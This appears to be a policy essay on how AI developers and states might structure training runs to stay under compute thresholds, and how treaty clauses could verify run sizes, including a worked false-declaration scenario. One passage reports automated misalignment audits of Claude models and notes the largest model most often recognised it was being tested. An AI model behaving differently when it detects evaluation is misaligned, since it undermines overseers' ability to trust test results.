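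Anthropic may also have crossed the line already with its biggest models. Vladimir Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10^26 operations, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too. He is guessing from prices, hardware and the published loss curves. If he's right, California's law covers the company anyway, and keeping its other models small would at most reduce the number of reports it has to publish.

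According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. This would be an odd request from a company deliberately staying below 10^26. Even if Anthropic wanted the change because strict rules hurt small rivals more, that motive would give it no reason to stay below the current threshold.

None of this rules out that someone at Anthropic trimmed a particular model. To find out, an outsider would need to know each model's planned and final size. Even then, the statistical test would be nearly useless because a company releases so few models in a year.

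Kaplan expects a change that would be a bigger problem for drafters than any past avoidance of the threshold. He thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't have to arrange that work to stay below the threshold.

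### Where avoidance goes

Kaplan raises a related avoidance problem with a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. Making a model look worse on tests of general ability would hurt the business much more, since the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie.

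Compute is somewhere between the two. A developer that gives up real computation usually loses something, but it loses much less if it can move the work to a stage that the limit doesn't cover. Kaplan compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss, but o3 was more capable because of its reinforcement learning, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining would have the same flaw.

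Avoidance can also change what developers build. Kaplan fears that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. In automated audits of four recent Claude models that went through post-training together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Even so, drafters should consider how a party would work around a limit before they decide what to count.

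### Adding related work together

The obvious remedy for structuring is to add related runs together and compare the total with the line, but it is hard to decide which runs count as related. A's three runs total 1.82 × 10^25 FLOP, so A would cross the line under a rule that combines everything one owner trains in 90 days, even if one run was for weather forecasts and another for translation. Under the same rule, any large laboratory would probably cross the line every quarter through small experiments alone.

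If the treaty adds up only runs that share parameters, or that use data one of the models generated, A might stay below the line. But then A would have to show the verifier how its runs are connected, which would reveal a good deal about what it is building. A could instead attest that no group of related runs exceeded 10^25. That discloses very little, but it lets A decide which runs are related.

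Alternatively, a treaty can prohibit any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid the line. This covers methods the drafters didn't foresee, but the verifier has to prove a motive, which would probably require an internal plan or an employee willing to talk. A sensible treaty would use the mechanical rule for ordinary cases and the purpose rule for the rest.

When several owners share a run, the simplest solution is to attribute the whole total to each of them. If A and a neighbour each contributed 6 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, both would report a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each would also have to list its own contribution separately, or the compute balance would count the same operations twice. This approach works only if both are parties to the treaty. If the neighbour isn't, A has to vouch for work that it may not be able to measure.

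Clusters need similar rules, and the Scher draft's ban on splitting them matters as much as its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a government could easily afford many unmonitored groups of that size. One group alone is too slow to be dangerous, but each additional group working on the same job weakens that protection. The ban also burdens honest owners. A university with five separate laboratories of 16 chips each might have to show that the laboratories don't work together, and inspectors would need to check the network connections and who controls the machines.

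Dean and Larsen avoid much of this by counting a company's total GPU-hours, which don't change when a run is split in two. But their scheme depends on sorting the total into work that advances capabilities and work that doesn't, so a company under pressure would have a reason to mislabel its research instead. They admit that their basic method couldn't withstand that pressure, and argue that extra audit measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the compute a party declares, the error for A would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the reporting line. For a company with ten times as much compute, it would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a whole run above the line.

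### Making the jump smaller

A single line gives parties a reason to structure their activity because crossing it triggers the whole restriction at once. Drafters could weaken that incentive by spreading the restriction over several lines. For example, a treaty could replace a three-month wait at 10^25 FLOP with a one-month wait at 5 × 10^24, a second month at 10^25 and a third at 2 × 10^25. By the earlier formula, a party would then never have a reason to shrink its run by more than about 9%, compared with 24% under the single line.

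However, if runs are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale, the same number of parties have a reason to trim. They are divided among three lines, which makes any bunching harder to see. More lines also lead to more disputes about borderline runs, and to more disclosure if each line needs its own flag. The main gain is that each act of avoidance matters less.

Random checks below the line also reduce the jump in burden at the line. If a run below the line has a one-in-five chance of receiving the same treatment as a run above it, crossing the line adds only four fifths as much expected burden. With a three-month wait, the largest run worth trimming would fall from 1.32 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. A one-in-two chance would lower it to 1.15 × 10^25, but inspectors would have to examine half of all runs below the line worldwide.

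They could save a lot of work by concentrating on runs above, say, half the line. For this they'd need figures, or at least a bin with an edge there, since A's flag doesn't show which runs are close to the line. The new edge would create its own smaller jump, and some parties would presumably stop just below it instead.

The Spanish study gives a reason to look well below the line as well as next to it. Firms outside the Large Taxpayers Unit reported taxable profits of about 5% on average, compared with 6% for the firms it monitored, and the gap persisted far from the €6 million line. Bunching was only the most visible part of the misreporting. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that Spain would gain substantially by extending the unit's work to smaller firms. Their conclusion applies only partly to compute agreements, because tax audits bring in money, whereas inspecting a small training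 run brings in none and may expose secrets.

Record-keeping is a less burdensome measure. The restaurants responded less to the line because even good auditors had few records to check. If A has to keep logs only for runs above 10^25 FLOP, an inspector who suspects structuring will find nothing to inspect. A treaty could require logs for runs of at least 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the line, which would cover all three of A's runs. A would have to share them only if inspectors asked.

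Companies may accept more intrusive checks. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator inside the company would see a run of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP as easily as one of 1.1 × 10^25, so the company would gain very little by staying just below the line. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to give each other the same access to a military data centre.

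### Moving the line

Spain kept its threshold at €6 million throughout the study period. The number of firms above it rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, mainly because of ordinary economic growth, while the unit's staff hardly grew. With a fixed compute threshold, cheaper chips can push more parties over it at the same time as better algorithms let the most capable developers fall below it.

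To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, a line of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A's two larger runs would be above the line after the first year, and all three would be above it after the second. The Scher draft lets the parties change its thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Daley also expects that the parties will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. He wants joint technical testing in short cycles that the parties can revise, because the scientists who prepared the monitoring for the nuclear test ban took two decades.

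Lowering a threshold also has drawbacks. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and could give richer laboratories an advantage. He said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year were below 10^26 FLOP, less than ten times the proposed threshold. His point about smaller developers still stands, but the compute gap between them and the frontier is smaller than he assumed.

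Debates about where to move the line will also give opponents a chance to attack the whole agreement. Daley warns that an opponent can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. He suggests that the parties jointly test evasion methods beforehand, using agreed scenarios, and publish how uncertain the results are without revealing details that would help someone cheat.

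If the parties announce in March that the threshold will fall in September, developers planning large runs have six months to start them under the old rule. Applying the new threshold to every run that starts after the announcement would remove the reason to hurry. But developers would then get no warning, and some would have to redo plans they had made in good faith, so the parties might allow exceptions for runs already forecast in writing.

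## Writing the clause: which form, for which item, to which recipient

A treaty can use different forms for different items and recipients. Country A could report the size of its cluster as a figure and report only whether each training run exceeded a threshold. It could also give an inspector a more precise answer than it gives the public. Drafters will find these choices easier if they start from the agreement's purpose.

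### Purpose first, then form

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how broad governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. If the goal is to enforce a cap, the claim is that no run exceeded a certain size. The verifier needs a yes or no for each run and some assurance that no runs were left out. The exact sizes matter only if the verifier doubts the answer.

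An agreement meant to give warning depends more on timing. Daley, whose own example is an agreement of this kind, points out that finding a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A rough forecast two weeks before a run is therefore more useful than an exact count two weeks after it. If the parties want to track totals, they need figures, because yes-or-no threshold attestations can't be added up to give the amount of compute used.

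| Item | To enforce a cap | To give warning | To track totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size | flag, backed by a sealed figure | forecast in a bin before the run, flag afterwards | figure |
| Cluster capacity | figure | figure | figure |
| Utilisation | one agreed rate | one agreed rate | measured rate |
| Unused capacity | proof that it couldn't hide a run above the cap | proof that it couldn't hide a run above the reporting line | figure |

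Cluster capacity is a figure in every column because satellites already reveal much of it and the compute balance requires it. Utilisation reveals how good a party's engineers are, and the balance can use an agreed rate instead. Parties to a warning agreement may well argue about unused capacity, because its owner will want to keep it private and a rival worried about surprise would most like to see it.

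Location can also be more or less precise. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes both coarse and fine location among the things verifiers can check now or will soon be able to.

For each item, drafters should ask what the recipient would do differently with a more precise answer. If no duty, inspection or warning depends on the extra precision, it only reveals the reporting party's posture. Drafters should also check whether the recipient could calculate a protected item from the others it receives.

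### Different precision for different readers

The European Union already varies the precision of disclosures by recipient. Its *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, has separate columns for the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for these models), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
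|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | at least two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Number of parameters | at least two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
| Size of training data | at least two significant figures | at least one significant figure | nothing |
| Training time | days, to at least one significant figure | one of four ranges | nothing |
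| Energy used for training | at least two significant figures | at least two significant figures | nothing |

Developers must give the third group its information without waiting for a request. The two kinds of regulator get theirs only after the AI Office requests it, states a legal basis and purpose, and limits the request to what is strictly necessary.

If A's largest run produced a model that A sold in Europe, the AI Office could obtain the figure, 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while a national authority would get only an order of magnitude. The form gives 10^24 as an example but doesn't specify whether 9.2 × 10^24 should be reported as 10^24 or rounded up to 10^25, so a treaty would have to state the rounding rule.

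The energy entry is a bigger problem. A's cluster draws about 10 megawatts, so 30 days of training would use about 7,200 megawatt-hours. A reader who knew the type of chip could convert this into 7.2 million chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the run would have used between 5.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The energy figure therefore reveals the run's compute to within a factor of three, when the compute entry was supposed to reveal it only to within a factor of ten. The extra precision hardly matters between European regulators, who all have to keep the information confidential, but a rival would certainly do the calculation.

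In a treaty between rivals, the rival may need more detail than any other reader. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), usually called New START, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The two sides shared a detailed database and notified each other of changes. Either could publish the totals, and each could release other data about its own forces, but neither could publish site coordinates, diagrams or the unique identifiers of weapons unless both agreed. When the first totals appeared, the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* called the information limited and urged both governments to publish more.

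The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the two sides exchanged lists of the number of warheads on each missile. Inspectors could then choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. A compute treaty could similarly give the rival a FLOP count without revealing the training code.

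New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined a Russian proposal to respect its central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). Its original offer had not included verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Something like an unaudited yes-or-no statement of compliance had replaced the exchange of detailed figures.

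### Whether the rival should see the raw data

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Other members have no right to the same access. Daley proposes "filterability", under which a jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified records and pass on only whether they show compliance.

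There is a good case for unfiltered data. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on verification based on their own analysis, and it's hard to imagine either accepting the word "compliant" from a secretariat it only half controls. A government can also compare the raw data with secret intelligence it would never hand over. If a filter has a bug, or the other side has tampered with it, it might report "compliant" every time. Two governments that analyse the same data separately are less likely to miss the same thing.

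The closest precedents also support direct checking. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's declarations, while international inspectors verified the declarations of states that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that it may be hard to find a third party everyone trusts for AI.

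The best argument for filtering is that it might let the verifier examine more. A would never let its rival's analysts read its training code, but it might let a secure facility rerun the code if the facility reported only "pass" or "fail". If A knows that everything inspectors collect will go to its rival, it will fight over what they may collect.

The Scher draft already makes concessions of this kind. It allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, partly because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. It also aims to give the technical body only the information it needs, so it too filters information, but at the point of collection. This protects secrets but may leave permanent gaps in the evidence. If a party filters its answer instead, it can keep the underlying records and produce them if someone challenges the answer.

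Such a filter is still unproven. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he accepts that this doesn't show a filter would work for a whole treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts' estimates for chip-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think states could verify rules about data-centre computation within a few years, using purpose-built hardware and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.

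The nuclear record doesn't settle the dispute. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of either system, though there were few attempts at serious violations.

The two approaches suit different items. A could share a chip register unfiltered, because a rival can use it directly and it reveals no code. Records of what the chips did are much more sensitive and should go through a filter. Sealed figures make the compromise easier, because the rival can hold the seals and check the proofs itself. It relies on the filter only to compare a sealed figure with the chips' records.

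### A clause for Country A and its rival

Suppose Country A and its rival, Country B, want early warning of each other's runs above 10^25 FLOP but have not agreed on a cap. The same clause binds both countries.

| Item | Joint secretariat receives | Rival receives | Public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP | forecast in a bin, 14 days before the start | the same forecast, but only if it is above 10^25 | nothing |
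| Run size, each week and at the end | sealed figure, with proof of whether it is above 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 | sealed figure and a flag at 10^25, with proof | yearly number of runs above 10^25 |
| Cluster capacity | full chip register | full chip register | national total |
| Utilisation | result of a calibration job | agreed rate of 40% | agreed rate of 40% |
| Unused capacity | idle days from power meters, and the sealed remainder | proof that the last four remainders total less than 10^25 | nothing |

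All serving goes into the compute balance as a sealed figure. The anti-splitting rules determine which work belongs to one run. The line at 5 × 10^24 FLOP replaces a guard band. Any run above it is checked in the secure facility, but B doesn't learn which runs these are. The forecast bins have edges at 5 × 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

B would learn from A's first return how large A's cluster is, that no run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and that the balance passed. B could also count the three sealed runs, unless A added a few empty seals. The secretariat would also know that two of the runs exceeded 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

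If B doubts a flag, it first asks A about it. The clause takes its timetable from Scher and colleagues, who give the other side 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but they chose five because AI moves quickly. If the explanation doesn't satisfy B, it can request another check in the facility. If B has specific evidence, it can demand, up to four times a year, that A open the sealed figure. A opens it to inspectors first, and to B only as a last resort.

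A must not be able to veto any of this. In the Scher draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, though doing so would look suspicious.

The clause should let A correct its own mistakes. New START required a party to offer reassurance if it realised its actions might look ambiguous, for example by explaining them in advance. Similarly, A could correct a flag within 30 days without penalty if no one had challenged it first.

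The parties can start before every part is ready. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. A and B could begin with registers and forecasts, add seals once both trusted the software, and start the facility checks after their own experts had tried to break in.

### An honest borderline run

A plans its run of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and sends the secretariat a forecast in the bin from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25. B hears nothing. When the run ends, the facility compares the sealed figure with the chips' records. The calibration job keeps the margin of error to 6%, so the true size is at most 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the flag of "none" stands.

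Meanwhile, B has watched the cluster's heat for 30 days and, assuming 50% utilisation, estimated that the run used 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP. B asks A about the run, and the secretariat confirms that the facility has checked it. B may still be suspicious, but an estimate that relies on an assumed utilisation isn't enough evidence to open the seal.

If the margin were 10%, the true size could be as high as 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. A would then notify B of a possible crossing, and nobody would record a violation. A loses very little by doing this in a warning agreement, but under a cap the same uncertainty could mean giving up the run.

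### A false flag

Suppose A secretly uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for that run and seals a figure of 9.2 × 10^24. A's chips reach 45% utilisation in training, but A holds them to 36% in the calibration job. The run lasts 39 days, but A claims it ended after 30.

The balance passes because A's chips did more work than they would have at the agreed rate of 40%. The facility check should catch the lie if the records come from independent network taps. If the parties haven't installed taps yet, A might be able to forge the records without being caught.

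Then an engineer gives B logs that show the job still running on day 35. B demands an opening, and the inspectors find the same job in the power readings for the missing days. They report a violation, and B receives the true figure. A was free to do a run of that size if it gave notice, so its offence is the false declaration. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. This clause could also require A to give B figures for all its runs for two years.

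By then, however, A has the model, and B has had no warning. The weekly seals are meant to make A lie sooner. The run crossed the threshold on day 26, so A had to file a false seal within a week, while the job was still running. If the engineer had come forward on day 26, B would still have had only about a week to respond before the run ended, after the five days for an explanation and the 24 hours that Scher and colleagues allow for access to a site.

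### A refusal to open a sealed figure

Under a cap, crossing the line is a violation, so counting a refusal as a crossing is enough. Here crossing is legal, so a party that had lied about its run would refuse, accept that the run counted as a crossing, and avoid being exposed as a liar. The penalty for refusing must therefore be at least as severe as the penalty for a flag proven false.

Treating refusal as a breach has a precedent. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States declared it noncompliant for refusing inspections, meetings and notifications, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. The United States didn't have to show that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a later assessment that Russia "may" have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024. A more definite assessment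 was presumably hard to make without inspections or notifications.

A might have an honest reason to refuse, such as a fear that the inspectors will pass on more than they should. The parties can reduce that risk by approving a list of inspectors in advance, as the Scher draft provides. If A still refuses, B should be able to withhold its own run reports, but both should keep exchanging registers and forecasts so that a dispute over one number doesn't end the whole exchange.

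### Signs that the clause is failing

The parties should agree in advance on what would count as failure and review it every year. For a warning agreement, the most direct measure is the number of days between a notice and the run crossing the threshold. If the typical gap shrinks to a day or two, the clause is failing, even if every declaration is true.

Frequent challenges are another bad sign. If B uses all four of its openings every year and A passes each time, B may be using challenges to gather information, or its outside estimates may be so poor that everything looks suspicious. Better calibration would help only with poor estimates. If B never challenges, that isn't necessarily a good sign either, since B may have stopped looking.

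B would have trouble noticing runs clustered just below the threshold, because it sees only flags. The secretariat can count the runs between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but there are so few runs that a cluster proves little. It should ask questions if A's capacity doubles but its largest run stays in that range for a year.

Unexplained remainders would cause the first problems. At the agreed rate, A's remainders of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP each would add up to a failure on its third return, even though it had hidden nothing. The clause includes power meters for this reason. If they show that the whole cluster stood idle for seven days in each period, the remainder falls to 2.2 × 10^24 and the yearly total to 8.8 × 10^24, which passes. But if A doubled its cluster and used it in the same way, the total would also double and A would fail again. The parties would then have to measure utilisation more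 precisely or accept a higher line.
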